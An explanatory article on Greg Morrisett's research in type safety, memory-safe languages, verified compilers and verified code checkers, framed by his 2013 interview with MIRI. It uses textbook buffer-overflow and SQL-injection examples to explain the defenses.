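# Greg Morrisett on formal verification and secure software, and his interview with MIRI

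## Greg Morrisett's work and his interview with MIRI

Greg Morrisett is a computer scientist who works on programming languages and computer security. He is dean and vice provost of Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City. For most of his career, he has studied how programming languages and their tools can rule out the flaws that attackers exploit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interviewed him in November 2013, when he was a professor at Harvard. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that researches the safety of AI systems smarter than humans.

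MIRI had only recently taken that name when it interviewed Morrisett. According to the Future of Life Institute (2015), the Singularity Institute rebranded itself in 2013, with a largely new staff, to concentrate on the scientific problems of making AI well behaved. MIRI (2016) later described its aim as a "deeper and more formal understanding" of smarter-than-human systems and of what their safety requires. At the time of the Morrisett interview, Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, was interviewing outside experts for the institute's blog, several of whom worked on proving things about software or building systems that must not fail. MIRI's *Research Updates* (2014) list Bob Constable on correct-by-construction programming and John Ridgway on safety-critical systems. In *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research*, Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed the founding deputy director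 of the National Security Agency's computer security center. A month before the Morrisett interview, Muehlhauser had told MIRI's supporters in *Greetings from the Executive Director* that proofs can raise confidence in a system's safety but cannot guarantee it. Morrisett had by then worked for almost twenty years on what one can guarantee about a program and what it takes to guarantee it.

### Compilers, types and proofs

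A compiler is a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions that a processor can carry out. Given the line "total = price + tax", it produces a few machine instructions that fetch two numbers from memory, add them and store the result. These instructions treat all data as patterns of bits, and nothing in an ordinary processor prevents it from adding the bits of a price to those of a customer's name.

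Type systems exist to prevent such mix-ups. They sort data into kinds, such as numbers, text and dates, and set rules for what a program may do with each. A type checker, usually part of the compiler, rejects programs that break the rules. In the Harvard Gazette's *The search for computer security* (2004), Morrisett compared his checking tools to a test that all the formulas for a speed use the same units, meters per second and not feet per second or miles per hour. Such a test catches a mixture of feet and meters but misses a wrong figure in the right unit, and ordinary type checking has the same limit.

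Catching a program's errors requires a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. Benjamin Pierce of the University of Pennsylvania, who worked with Morrisett on a secure computer called SAFE, described one to Muehlhauser (2014), in *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures*. Pierce and two colleagues wrote Unison, a program that keeps two copies of a set of files in step. They required that at the end of a run every part of the files be either up to date with the other copy or unchanged from the start. A run can end at any time, because the user kills the program, the connection drops or one of the machines restarts, so the rule has to hold throughout. The programmers had to do extra work in many parts of the code to satisfy it, and Pierce thought that finding all those places afterwards would have been nearly impossible.

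Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, or a model of it, meets its specification. For example, a program might compute the absolute value of a number x by returning −x if x is negative and x otherwise. The specification is that the result is never negative and equals either x or −x. Testing would check some inputs, while a proof covers all of them in two cases. If x is not negative, the result is x, which is not negative. If x is negative, the result is −x, which is positive.

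That proof is complete for mathematical integers but fails for standard 32-bit integers, which run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The smallest has no positive counterpart, and in Java the program returns it unchanged. A random test has about one chance in four billion of hitting this input. Someone trying to prove the specification for 32-bit integers gets stuck on exactly this input, while someone proving it for mathematical integers never encounters the problem. A proof about a model therefore applies to a real machine only as far as the model matches that machine.

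People make mistakes in proofs too, especially long, tedious ones. A proof assistant, such as Coq (now called Rocq) or Lean, is software that checks every step. In the 32-bit example, Coq would accept the case where x is not negative but leave the negative case unproved until the user fixed the program or changed the specification to exclude the bad input. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and the talk *Provably Safe AI*, from the research organization FAR.AI, puts the size of a basic checker at 300 lines of code. Someone who relies on a proof therefore doesn't have to trust whoever found it.

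### From Carnegie Mellon to Cornell Tech

Morrisett earned a degree in mathematics and computer science at the University of Richmond in 1989 and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 1995, under Robert Harper and Jeannette Wing. In his thesis, "Compiling with Types", he used a program's types during translation, whereas compilers commonly discard them after checking them.

In 1996 Morrisett became an assistant professor at Cornell. According to a biography from that period, hosted by Dartmouth, he was already working on how computers can safely run code from strangers. His group later developed typed assembly language, which carries types down into machine code, and Cyclone, a safe variant of the C programming language. Cornell gave him tenure in 2002, according to ACM SIGAda's *Greg Morrisett* (2012), and he spent a sabbatical in 2003–04 at Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, England.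 There he helped develop Microsoft's tools for finding security flaws in production code and worked with a student on a tool that inserts security checks into existing programs, according to *PECASE* (Morrisett 2007), his final report to the US Air Force on a research grant.

He moved to Harvard in 2004, where machine-checked proof became a larger part of his work, in projects such as RockSalt, a small verified checker for untrusted code, and SAFE. He also served as an associate dean and later as director of Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society. He returned to Cornell in 2015 as dean of computing and information science, and in 2019 he took over Cornell Tech. According to QS's *Greg Morrisett*, he is responsible there for the degree programs, research, faculty recruitment, and the campus's dealings with companies and investors.

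He has also continued his research. The Simons Foundation's *Greg Morrisett* describes his recent work as being on provably correct and secure software, with a focus on cryptographic schemes, machine learning and compilers. The wording suggests that machine learning is one of several kinds of software he wants to prove things about. Neither that biography nor the longer *Prof. Greg Morrisett*, from INSAIT, a research institute in Bulgaria, mentions risks from advanced AI.

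### His views on computer security

Morrisett described his general views on security well before the MIRI interview. In 2004 he told the Harvard Gazette that programmers' rule of thumb was one bug for every 100 to 1,000 lines of code. Windows had roughly 50 million lines at the time, so the rule implies 50,000 to 500,000 bugs. Not every bug is a security hole, but an attacker may need only one hole. Morrisett concluded that people could not do the checking unaided, saying, "We need automation."

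But Morrisett did not think better bug-finding tools would be enough, because attackers can run the same tools on the same programs and exploit any bug that the defender misses or fixes too late. Users at the time decided for themselves whether to trust an email attachment or a new program, and he wanted to shift that burden to the software's builder. He looked forward to "a day when you don't have to 'trust' a code". The user would state rules for acceptable code, the builder would supply a proof that the program follows them, and the user's computer would check the proof.

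Computer scientists call this arrangement proof-carrying code, and INSAIT lists it among Morrisett's research subjects. It works even if the builder is careless or hostile, because a false proof fails the check and any program with a valid proof follows the rules. But the user has to choose the right rules. A program can provably stay within its own memory and still send the user's passwords to a stranger if no rule forbids it. Morrisett did not present the idea as a complete answer either. He told the Gazette that the next questions would be ethical, legal and social, and that he was frustrated to see policy-makers make decisions without understanding the limits of technology.

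Morrisett was more specific about those limits in *The Engineering Challenges of Trustworthy Computing*, the abstract of a 2007 lecture. He noted that most essential software is written in C and C++, which do not enforce even simple safeguards. Safer languages such as Java could in principle stop many attacks, but they take more time and memory, and nobody wanted to pay to rewrite Windows. He also asked how much assurance a rewrite in Java would provide, since a modern Java system relied on more than half a million lines of error-prone C and Java's type system gave only a fairly weak guarantee.

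The alternatives in the lecture also had drawbacks, and Morrisett wrote that "none of these approaches is a panacea." Software fault isolation, which confines untrusted machine code to its own region of memory, works on existing programs, but its guarantees are relatively weak and it slows programs down significantly. Proof-carrying code could offer finer protection with little slowdown, but someone has to produce a difficult proof.

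In February 2010 he talked about the same problems with Gary McGraw, a security expert and childhood friend, on The Silver Bullet Security Podcast. McGraw published the conversation in print later that year as *Silver Bullet Talks with Greg Morrisett* (McGraw, 2010). The two discussed why choosing a good programming language matters more than code review. The 2004 figures support this view, since a reviewer finds bugs one at a time in a program that may hold hundreds of thousands, while a language can make a whole class of them impossible. The advice is much easier to follow for new software. Morrisett had argued in 2007 that changing languages was too expensive for the tens of millions of lines of code that already existed.

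### The interview

A clean-slate project avoids that difficulty by giving up compatibility with existing systems and designing new hardware, a new operating system and a new programming language. SAFE was such a project, funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Preliminary Design of the SAFE Platform*, an early paper by DeHon, Karel, Morrisett and others, starts from the observation that computer systems "remain distressingly insecure".

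According to Muehlhauser's later account, the MIRI interview covered SAFE and computer security in general. The interview, titled "Greg Morrisett on Secure and Reliable Systems", appears in Muehlhauser's list of blog posts between a post that MIRI (2013) dates to November 4, 2013 and the institute's newsletter of November 18. The timing suited the subject, since *SAFE* (Chiricescu, DeHon and colleagues, 2013), a paper with fourteen authors including Morrisett, is from a conference held on November 12 to 14 of that year.

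Six months later, Muehlhauser asked about SAFE again in his interview with Pierce. The SAFE team had proved properties of models of the system's core and tested other parts with random inputs, since fully verifying the operating system was out of reach for a small group. Muehlhauser asked Pierce to give betting odds on the security this achieved, compared with a proof for the whole operating system. He said he had heard others doubt the value of such proofs because many security holes come from dangers that nobody thought to write into the specification, and a proof does not help against those. He also asked whether a highly complex system must be designed for safety from the start, or whether its makers can aim for performance first and patch it afterwards. He did not frame these questions in terms of AI, and Pierce answered with examples from operating systems, web servers and file synchronization.

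## Type safety and the software flaws it removes

Type safety partly answers the doubt about proofs that Muehlhauser passed on to Pierce. For one family of dangers, the designers of a language write one specification that covers every program in the language. Much of Morrisett's work before SAFE tried to bring this guarantee to machine code and C, which lacked it.

### The theorem

The usual slogan is that well-typed programs don't go wrong. In lectures at the University of Oregon, Morrisett, in *Type Theory meets Effects*, turned it into a theorem in four steps. Start with an abstract machine, a mathematical stand-in for a computer. Its state is a pair ⟨σ, c⟩, where σ is the memory (the value each variable holds) and c is the code still to run. Then write transition rules, which fix what a single step does. For example,

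⟨σ, x := 42; c⟩ ⇒ ⟨σ{x→42}, c⟩

means that the instruction x := 42 stores 42 in x and leaves c to run. In some states no rule applies and the machine halts, so the designer sorts these states into good and bad. A state in which the program has finished with an answer is good. A state in which the next thing to do is "Bob" / true, dividing a name by a truth value, is bad. Finally, prove that code which passes the type checker never reaches a bad state.

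A language's designers decide which program states count as bad. Morrisett noted that he could add a rule that makes "Bob" / true evaluate to 42, or count an ordinary exit from the program as bad. Calling a language type-safe therefore means little without knowing which states its designers chose.

The proof normally rests on two lemmas, which Robert Harper, Morrisett's doctoral adviser, gives in their textbook form. In Harper (2016), in *Type Safety*, they read:

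- Preservation: if an expression e has type τ and e ⇒ e′, then e′ has type τ.
- Progress: if e has type τ, then either e is a finished value or there is some e′ with e ⇒ e′.

The expression (2 + 3) + 4 has the type "number". The progress lemma guarantees that it can take a step, here to 5 + 4. The preservation lemma guarantees that 5 + 4 is still a number, so progress applies again and the next step gives 9, a finished value. The general proof is by induction on the number of steps. The starting program is well-typed, each step keeps it well-typed, and a well-typed program is never stuck, so no sequence of steps ends in a stuck state. Both lemmas are needed, because without preservation a program could step into an ill-typed state and get stuck there, and without progress a well-typed state could itself be stuck. The theorem does not guarantee that the program finishes or that its result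 is the intended one.

Real languages also take a shortcut that Morrisett called cheating. A type checker usually cannot tell whether a divisor will be zero, so designers make 42 / 0 raise an exception, which stops the program unless other code handles it, and classify the exception as a good state. They do the same for out-of-range array positions and for null pointers, which are memory addresses that point to nothing. He called this "Better than a code injection attack", but "little comfort when your airplane crashes."

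C is not type-safe. Its standard leaves the effect of many operations undefined, such as writing past the end of an array. On a real processor, such a write usually overwrites whatever is stored there, regardless of its type, so preservation fails. Type safety therefore depends on memory safety, the guarantee that a program accesses only memory it is allowed to use, and only while it is allowed to use it.

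### Twelve bytes in an eight-byte buffer

*Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, a 2026 keynote by DARPA program manager Dan Wallach, shows the damage with a small C program that checks a password. The program reserves an 8-byte buffer for the user's input and, typically, 4 bytes for a whole number called "success", which starts at 0. It copies the input into the buffer, sets "success" to 1 if the buffer matches the password, and prints a welcome if "success" is anything but 0. The copying function continues until it reaches the zero byte that ends every C string, without checking whether the input fits in the buffer.

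Suppose the compiler has put the buffer at addresses 1000 to 1007 and "success" directly after it, at 1008 to 1011. An attacker types the letter "a" eleven times, which makes 12 bytes with the closing zero. The first eight bytes fill the buffer, and the last four (three letters and the zero) overwrite "success". On an ordinary PC, "success" now holds 6,381,921. The comparison with the password fails, but nothing sets "success" back to 0, so the program lets the attacker in. The real password in Wallach's example has eight characters, so even an honest user overruns the buffer by one byte. That byte is a zero written over a zero, so ordinary use would not reveal the bug.

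Attackers can often do more than change one number. Morrisett's *Unifying Disparate Tools in Software Security* (2008) explains that a buffer often sits near a return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the current procedure ends. A longer input can replace that address with one that points into the input itself. If the attacker has filled the input with machine instructions, the processor runs them.

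Cyclone, the safe variant of C that Morrisett's group developed with Trevor Jim of AT&T, stops both attacks with a "fat" pointer. An ordinary C pointer holds one address, while a fat pointer holds three: the start of the buffer (1000), the first address beyond it (1008) and the current position. Before each write, the program compares the current position with the other two. The first eight bytes pass this check. At the ninth, the current position is 1008, so the program raises an exception instead of writing, and "success" stays 0. The attacker cannot get in this way but can still crash the program, which matters for a server that people depend on.

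### Typed assembly language

All this assumes that the compiler translates correctly. In *Language-Based Security for Extensible Systems*, their final report on an Air Force grant, Schneider and Morrisett (2004) wrote that the Cyclone compiler and its tools came to well over 200,000 lines and probably contained bugs an attacker could exploit. Typed assembly language makes it possible to check the compiler's output instead of trusting the compiler and its tools.

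Morrisett's textbook chapter *Typed Assembly Language* describes the simplest version, which has a few registers (the processor's storage slots), instructions to copy and add, and jumps to labelled blocks of code. Each label has a type that lists what every register must hold when the program reaches it. The running example multiplies two numbers by repeated addition. Its labels require r1, r2 and r3 to hold integers and r4 to hold the label of the code to return to. The checker reads one instruction at a time and updates its list of register types. An addition requires two integers and produces an integer. At a jump, the checker compares the current list with the one on the target label and rejects the program if they don't match.

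If a faulty compiler ended the multiplication with a jump to r1 instead of r4, the program would treat the number in r1 as an address and try to continue there. The abstract machine has no rule for jumping to an integer, so it would get stuck. The type checker rejects the code because r1 holds an integer. Under the soundness theorem, which combines progress and preservation, every well-typed machine state has a next state that is also well-typed. Controlling jumps also prevents programs from skipping safety checks. Otherwise, a hostile program could jump past the code that tests whether it may read a file, directly to the code that reads it.

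Memory is harder to keep type-safe than registers, because two pointers may lead to the same place. If a program stores an integer through one pointer in a place that should hold a label, a later jump through the other pointer will use the integer as a label. Morrisett's chapter handles this with two kinds of pointer. Programs can copy shared pointers freely, but the type of what they point to can never change. Unique pointers allow the type to change, but programs cannot copy them.

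Morrisett, Crary and colleagues applied the approach to a real processor family in *TALx86*, which covers a large part of the instruction set of Intel's 32-bit processors. According to Schneider and Morrisett, the checker was about 20,000 lines long, a tenth of the size of the Cyclone tools. It replaces the compiler in the trusted computing base, meaning the hardware, software and assumptions that must be right for a security guarantee to hold. The guarantee still depends on the checker being correct and on the abstract machine behaving like the processor. It covers only type safety, so the checker would accept code from a compiler that turned every addition into a subtraction.

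### Cyclone and what it cost

Cyclone grew out of the need for a source language that could be compiled to typed assembly language. In *Cyclone*, Jim, Morrisett and colleagues (2002) wanted the safety of Java while leaving C programmers in control of how data is laid out in memory. Fat pointers, marked with a question mark, allow arithmetic on addresses but take three times the space of ordinary pointers. An ordinary pointer, marked with an asterisk as in C, holds a single address. The programmer may not do arithmetic on it, and the compiler inserts a null check where one might be needed. A pointer marked with @ can never be null, so it needs no check. Declaring a function's argument with @ moves the check from inside the function to its callers, where the programmer can often do it once for many calls.

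Null and bounds checks do not catch a pointer that was once valid but no longer is. When a C function returns, the program reuses the memory that held its local variables, so a pointer into that memory now leads to other data. The C compiler gcc warned about a function that returned the address of its own buffer, but not if the programmer first copied the address into a second variable. Cyclone assigns every object to a region, a stretch of memory that the program frees all at once, and makes the region part of the pointer's type. The type checker then rejects any use of a pointer after its region has been freed. Because it analyzes one function at a time, programmers sometimes have to add annotations. For a function that joins two strings, the programmer states that the result is in the same region as the first argument.

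At first, regions and garbage collection (automatic recovery of unused memory) were the only ways to free memory that outlives a function, and C's "free" command did nothing. Later versions added unique pointers and regions that a program can release at any time. *A Type-Safe Dialect of C* (Morrisett, 2005) reports that, in a packet-forwarding test with the media server MediaNet, these additions cut peak memory from 840 to 8 kilobytes and raised throughput from 50 to 74 megabytes a second.

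To measure how much work it takes to move old code, Jim and colleagues converted twelve C programs totaling 18,627 lines and changed 1,452 of those lines, about 8%. The web programs ran nearly as fast as in C, while the slowest computation took almost three times as long. The conversion also exposed out-of-bounds accesses in three of the twelve programs. One, an algebra program from the mid-1980s, gave unpredictable answers on four of the ten test cases that came with it. Another, a web server, had the faulty line in the code protecting its password file.

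Three years later Grossman, Hicks and colleagues (2005), in *Cyclone*, found that Cyclone was about 60% slower than C on a set of small benchmarks, and Java 6.5 times slower. Without the two tests on which Java did exceptionally badly, Cyclone was 40% slower and Java three times slower. Small benchmarks that only compute are also the worst case for run-time checks. Morrisett reported that the Cyclone version of the Boa web server came within 2% of the C version's speed.

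In his 2005 talk, Morrisett acknowledged Cyclone's drawbacks. He said porting was "still too painful" and thought the language better suited to new systems code than to old. The compiler had grown to about 50,000 lines, and the team kept finding subtle bugs in the analyses meant to guarantee safety. He asked whether anyone should trust it. The 2002 version translated Cyclone into C and compiled the result with gcc, so users had to trust two compilers, a dependence that typed assembly language was meant to avoid.

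Cyclone remained a research language, but its ideas spread. *On Memory Management and Rust* (2017) lists it among the influences on Rust, now the leading memory-safe language for low-level software. *Proposal for regions*, an early design document for Rust, gives the example of a function that returns one of its two arguments, with a note that both arguments and the result share a region. Cyclone's note on joining strings serves the same purpose.

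### Do attackers move on?

Morrisett never thought that memory safety would end attacks. He wrote in the abstract of his 2010 conference paper, *Integrating Types and Specifications for Secure Software Development*, that type-safe languages rule out code injection through buffer overruns, but "attackers simply shift" to mistakes above the level of the language's basic operations, and he gave SQL injection as an example.

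Programs use SQL to query databases. Suppose a shop's website finds a customer's orders with a query containing `name = '...'` and inserts the customer's name between the quotation marks. An attacker enters the name `x' OR '1'='1`. The first quotation mark closes the name, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns everyone's orders. The program only joined pieces of text, which any type-safe language allows, and it wrote nothing outside its buffer.

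Attackers have since had little reason to shift away from memory errors in C and C++. Wallach, citing data that Microsoft presented in 2023, says memory errors are involved in roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows. In his 2007 report to the Air Force, Morrisett attributed over half of the successful attacks recorded by the Computer Emergency Response Team to buffer overruns. The two figures count different things, so they do not show a rise, but memory errors clearly persist where the old languages remain.

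Android is a better test, because Google has been writing sensitive parts of it in Rust for several years. *The Great Refactor*, a 2025 policy proposal by Bradley and Sastry, reports that the memory-safety share of Android's vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% in six years. About three quarters of the remaining flaws are therefore of other kinds. This fits Morrisett's argument, but the share would also fall if memory flaws became rarer and nothing else changed. If a system starts with 76 memory flaws and 24 others, and the memory flaws drop to 8 while the others stay at 24, the memory share falls to 25% and the total falls by about two thirds. The share alone therefore doesn't show whether attackers found new flaws elsewhere or just had fewer to choose from.

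Individual cases do support him. The Log4j vulnerability of 2021, which let attackers into systems around the world, including networks of US state governments, was in a library written in Java. Bradley and Sastry note that it was not a memory error, and they expect attackers to turn to other methods, especially social engineering, as memory flaws become rarer. Morrisett therefore seems right that attackers will move to other methods, though "simply" makes the move sound easier than it is. An attacker who could run any code through an overrun may have to work harder or settle for a less powerful attack.

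### Translating C into Rust

Besides objecting that rewriting old code costs too much, Morrisett said in 2008 that it would probably introduce as many bugs as it removed. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. One reply is to leave most old code alone and use Rust for new code and the most exposed parts, as Google did with Android. The other is to automate the rewriting.

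Bradley and Sastry want to use AI to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code by 2030 for about $100 million, or $1 a line, a thousandth of the industry estimate. Their budget covers fifteen Rust engineers to validate the translations over five years. Each would have to check more than 5,000 lines per working day, which is faster than anyone reviews security-critical code. The plan therefore depends on automatic tests to show that the new code does what the old code did, and Bradley and Sastry concede that even extensive tests may not be enough.

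Language models can do this translation. When asked to rewrite the password program in safe, simple Rust, Google's Gemini removed the overflow, renamed the buffer "password" and added a sensible response for when the user supplies no input. In TRACTOR, DARPA's program for translating C to Rust, six teams started work in June 2025 with approaches ranging from machine learning to programming-language theory. When Wallach gave his keynote, he had results only from small, purpose-written tests and thought it was too early to name a winner.

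He thinks it is harder to get evidence that the translation is equivalent than to translate the code. Old projects often lack good tests, and it is not obvious what "equivalent" should mean when the old code is the only specification. An equivalent version of the password program would still let in anyone who typed eleven letters. Somebody has to decide which behavior was intended, and if a library has thousands of users, some may rely on behavior that its developers consider a bug.

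Another objection concerns Rust's "unsafe" blocks, which allow operations that the compiler does not check. An older, purely mechanical tool, c2rust, turns a three-line C program into about thirty lines of unsafe Rust. The result keeps the original's faults, including a crash when the user gives no name, and is hardly any safer. In handwritten code, however, unsafe blocks can be short, and reviewers know where to look. As with typed assembly language, this reduces what one must trust but does not eliminate it. Wallach accordingly says only that Android has substantially fewer memory-safety flaws.

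### Types that state a policy

Translating a program into a type-safe language does not remove its errors of logic. In November 2025 a Rust program at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, tried to take a value from a container that turned out to be empty. Rust stopped the program, as its rules require, which caused an outage. Type safety worked as designed, and the case resembles Morrisett's remark about the airplane. Schneider and Morrisett, who called type safety "necessary but insufficient", had defended stopping at the point of failure on the narrower grounds that it limits the damage and makes the true cause easier to find.

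Morrisett's remedy was to use more precise types. In the Oregon lectures he gave division a type that requires a nonzero divisor, and array access a type that requires the position to be within the array. The compiler must then establish that these conditions hold before the program runs, so no exception is needed. Types can also express an application's own policy. The shop's website could give customers' input its own type, so that the program cannot insert it into a query until a function has made the quotation marks harmless. Jif, a dialect of Java that Morrisett cited in 2008, lets programmers label data as secret and rejects programs in which that data could reach a public output.

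Type checking then stops being fully automatic. When the Cyclone team tried such checking on 70,000 lines of their own compiler, their tools showed that 95% of the null and bounds checks were unnecessary. About 1,000 checks remained, and Morrisett pointed out that these were shallow properties, far simpler than the correctness of a whole program. He concluded that a language should not limit programmers to what its tools can prove today. Where the automation fails, programmers should be able to write the proof themselves and have the machine check it.

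## Verified compilers, verified checkers and the SAFE computer

Programmers usually prove things about source code, but a faulty compiler can produce code for which those proofs don't hold. Typed assembly language catches only the compiler's type errors. A verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program prescribes, so proofs about the source also hold for the output. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy of INRIA, the French national research institute for computer science. Morrisett later used CompCert's library for machine integers.

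### What CompCert's theorem covers

Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, writes S ⇓ B when program S runs with observable behavior B. The behavior consists of the program's input and output operations and the way the run ends. A run can finish, continue forever or "go wrong", which means that it attempts an undefined operation. The theorem is that for every source program S, compiled program C and behavior B,

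if Comp(S) = OK(C), S ⇓ B, and B is not a "going wrong" behavior, then C ⇓ B.

Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler produced code rather than an error message. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, as Leroy points out, so showing that CompCert is useful requires ordinary testing.

The theorem also requires that the source program not go wrong. The password program from Wallach's keynote writes past the end of its buffer when given eleven letters, so the theorem guarantees nothing about what the compiled version does with that input, and it may let the attacker in. Seven letters or fewer fit in the buffer, so the compiled program must then behave as written. Leroy exempts runs that go wrong because a good compiler may remove the fault. If a program divides by zero and never uses the result, the compiler can drop the division, and the program then runs normally.

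If a source program doesn't go wrong, anything proved about its observable behavior also holds for the program CompCert compiles from it. For example, if a proof shows that the source program prints the sum of two numbers, the compiled program will print the sum too. According to CompCert's manual, observable behavior does not include running time or memory use. The theorem therefore doesn't protect against an attacker who works out a secret from how long a computation takes.

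CompCert translates C to assembly language in 15 passes. Each pass has its own proof, and the proofs combine because if two passes each preserve behavior, running one after the other does too. Leroy also describes a shortcut for complicated passes, in which unproved code does the translation and a verified checker compares the result with the original. Only the checker needs a proof, because compilation stops with an error if the checker cannot establish that the two are equivalent.

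According to the manual, about 90% of the compiler's algorithms are proved correct, including all the optimizations. The code CompCert generates runs about 10% slower than gcc's at the first level of optimization, and about twice as fast as gcc's unoptimized code.

### Where the bugs were

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. A compiler that disagreed with the rest was probably at fault. The hard part was generating programs with only one correct output, since the C standard leaves 191 kinds of behavior undefined and lets the compiler choose in another 52.

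Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC produced code that evaluated 1 as greater than 255.

CompCert's few bugs were in the parts without proofs or in the assumptions behind the proofs. Six silent errors came from the unverified front end, which prepares the C text for the verified passes. In one, CompCert incorrectly compared −1 with a number that could only be 0 or 1. Two other bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert tried to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory with an instruction whose 16-bit field cannot hold a number that large. The model did not include this limit, so the proof still succeeded. The assembler, the program that turns assembly language into machine code, rejected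 the instruction.

Yang and colleagues found no errors in the middle stage of CompCert, where optimization happens, though they had found them there in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011 they had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler they could no longer catch generating wrong code.

John Regehr, a member of the Csmith team, later repeated the test on newer versions of CompCert. He ran a million random programs through version 2.0 and another million through 2.1, and found no mistranslation. But GCC with its optimizations switched off failed only once in the two million, so CompCert's practical advantage is that it can optimize and stay reliable. Leroy replied to Regehr that Csmith had found cases in which CompCert stopped with an internal error. The theorem allows such errors, but they are still a nuisance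 for users.

In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined everything that could still make CompCert produce wrong code. None of the bugs they list was in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints assembly instructions. A variant of CompCert printed "and" instead of "nand", which gives the opposite result. On four processor families, CompCert itself could compile a memory-copying operation into wrong code without warning.

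Some errors in the specification were harmless only by luck. CompCert's developers had listed which registers certain operations overwrite, and on several processors the list was incomplete. No existing optimization relied on the missing entries, but a developer could have added one that did, proved it correct and still produced a compiler that generated wrong code.

Coq is also part of the trusted computing base, and its developers have found about one critical bug a year in it. Monniaux and Boulmé think such a bug is very unlikely to lead anyone to prove a false theorem about CompCert by accident. They would rather see systematic tests of the printing code and the processor models, which interest specialists in proof assistants less but are where the bugs have been.

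Two proofs also do not automatically combine into a larger one. seL4 is an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of its C code. Its lead designer, Gernot Heiser, prefers to compile it with gcc and check the output separately rather than use CompCert, because he cannot be certain that CompCert and the seL4 proofs make the same assumptions about C.

### Confining a stranger's machine code

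A verified compiler doesn't help someone who receives a program as machine code from a stranger. Google faced this problem with Native Client, a part of the Chrome browser that let web pages run machine code because it is faster than JavaScript. Native Client relied on software fault isolation, which McCamant and Morrisett had adapted to Intel's x86 processors in their 2006 paper *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture*.

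Suppose a program may write only to the 16 megabytes between the hexadecimal addresses 20000000 and 20ffffff. Before each write, a tool inserts an instruction that keeps only the bits that are 1 in both the address and 20ffffff. The address 31234567 becomes 20234567, which is inside the region. Some addresses instead end up in the first 16 megabytes of memory, so the system leaves that area unused. A hostile program can still corrupt its own data, but no other data.

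The program must not be able to jump past the inserted instruction. This is hard to prevent on x86 processors because their instructions vary in length, up to 15 bytes, and a jump can land in the middle of one. For example, the bytes b8 cd 80 00 00 put the number 32,973 in a register. If the program jumps to the second byte, the processor reads cd 80, which on 32-bit Linux is a request to the operating system. A checker that reads the code from the beginning would miss this instruction.

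McCamant and Morrisett divided the code into 16-byte blocks. Their tool adds instructions that do nothing, so that no real instruction crosses a block boundary. It rounds the target of every computed jump down to the start of a block and keeps each protective instruction in the same block as the write or jump it protects. On a standard set of benchmarks, programs ran 21% slower on average.

Google used 32-byte blocks. On 32-bit processors, it relied on the hardware's segment registers to confine a program's reads and writes to the program's own memory. Its checker had to make sure that a program followed the rules for jumps and never changed those registers.

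The security of the arrangement depends on the checker. Google's programmers wrote their checker by hand in about 600 C statements, and a contest Google held showed that early versions had exploitable bugs. McCamant and Morrisett had a machine-checked proof that their own checker's rules were sound for seven instructions, but they had not proved that the checker applied those rules correctly, and other researchers later found bugs in the part that decodes instructions.

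### RockSalt

In *RockSalt* (2012), Morrisett, Tan and colleagues generated most of a new checker automatically. They first described x86 instructions as patterns of bits, which they could copy almost directly from the tables in Intel's manual. They then defined three patterns of acceptable code:

- an instruction that does not jump and leaves the segment registers alone
- a jump to a fixed address
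- an instruction that rounds down an address in a register, followed at once by a jump to that address

The checker rejects everything else.

A procedure in Coq turns each pattern into a table. It works out what would remain of the pattern after each of the 256 possible bytes. For example, after the byte e8, which begins one form of the call instruction, four bytes of address remain. Each different remainder becomes a numbered state, and the procedure repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The largest table has 61 states.

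To check a program, RockSalt reads a byte, looks up the next state and continues until it has recognized or rejected an instruction. It records where each match starts and where each fixed jump leads. At the end, it confirms that each of these jumps leads to a recorded start and that every 32nd byte is also a recorded start.

Morrisett and colleagues proved that if RockSalt accepts a program, and the browser loads it with separate segments for code and data, the program reads and writes only its data segments and leaves its code segment only through permitted entry points. The proof resembles the preservation lemma for type safety. A state is safe if the segment registers and the code are unchanged and the next instruction is at a recorded start. The proof shows that a program in a safe state is in a safe state again after one step, or after two if it is rounding an address down and then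 jumping to it.

The checker is only about 80 lines of Coq. The definitions, including the x86 model, come to about 5,000 lines, and the proofs add another 10,000. RockSalt checked a program compiled from 200,000 lines of C in 0.24 seconds, while Google's checker took 0.90 seconds. An earlier verified checker, for ARM processors, needed about two and a half hours for 300 instructions.

The version meant for Chrome was a handwritten C translation of less than 100 lines, which the team did not prove correct. They compared it with Google's checker on more than 2,000 programs generated by Csmith, and the two always agreed. Google's checker was longer, at 600 statements, partly because it also handled floating-point and other instructions that RockSalt did not.

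The proof also depends on the accuracy of the x86 model. In Harvard SEAS's *NaCl to give way to RockSalt* (2012), Joseph Tassarotti, an undergraduate who built and tested much of the model, compared this to calculating an object's path from Newton's laws, where the result is only as accurate as the laws.

The team therefore turned the model into a simulator and ran the same programs on it and on a real processor, comparing the registers after every instruction. They checked more than 10 million instructions in about 60 hours. They also tested randomly generated instructions, because compilers never use some of the valid ones. But the model defined the effects of just over 70 of more than 1,000 instructions, and it left out interrupts and multiple processors.

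Morrisett and colleagues found one mistake in the model when they tried to prove that no sequence of bytes could stand for two different instructions. The proof failed because they had copied one bit wrongly in a rare form of the MOV instruction, which made it overlap with another instruction. Their tests with compiled programs had missed the mistake because compilers hardly ever produce that form.

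### A computer that labels its data

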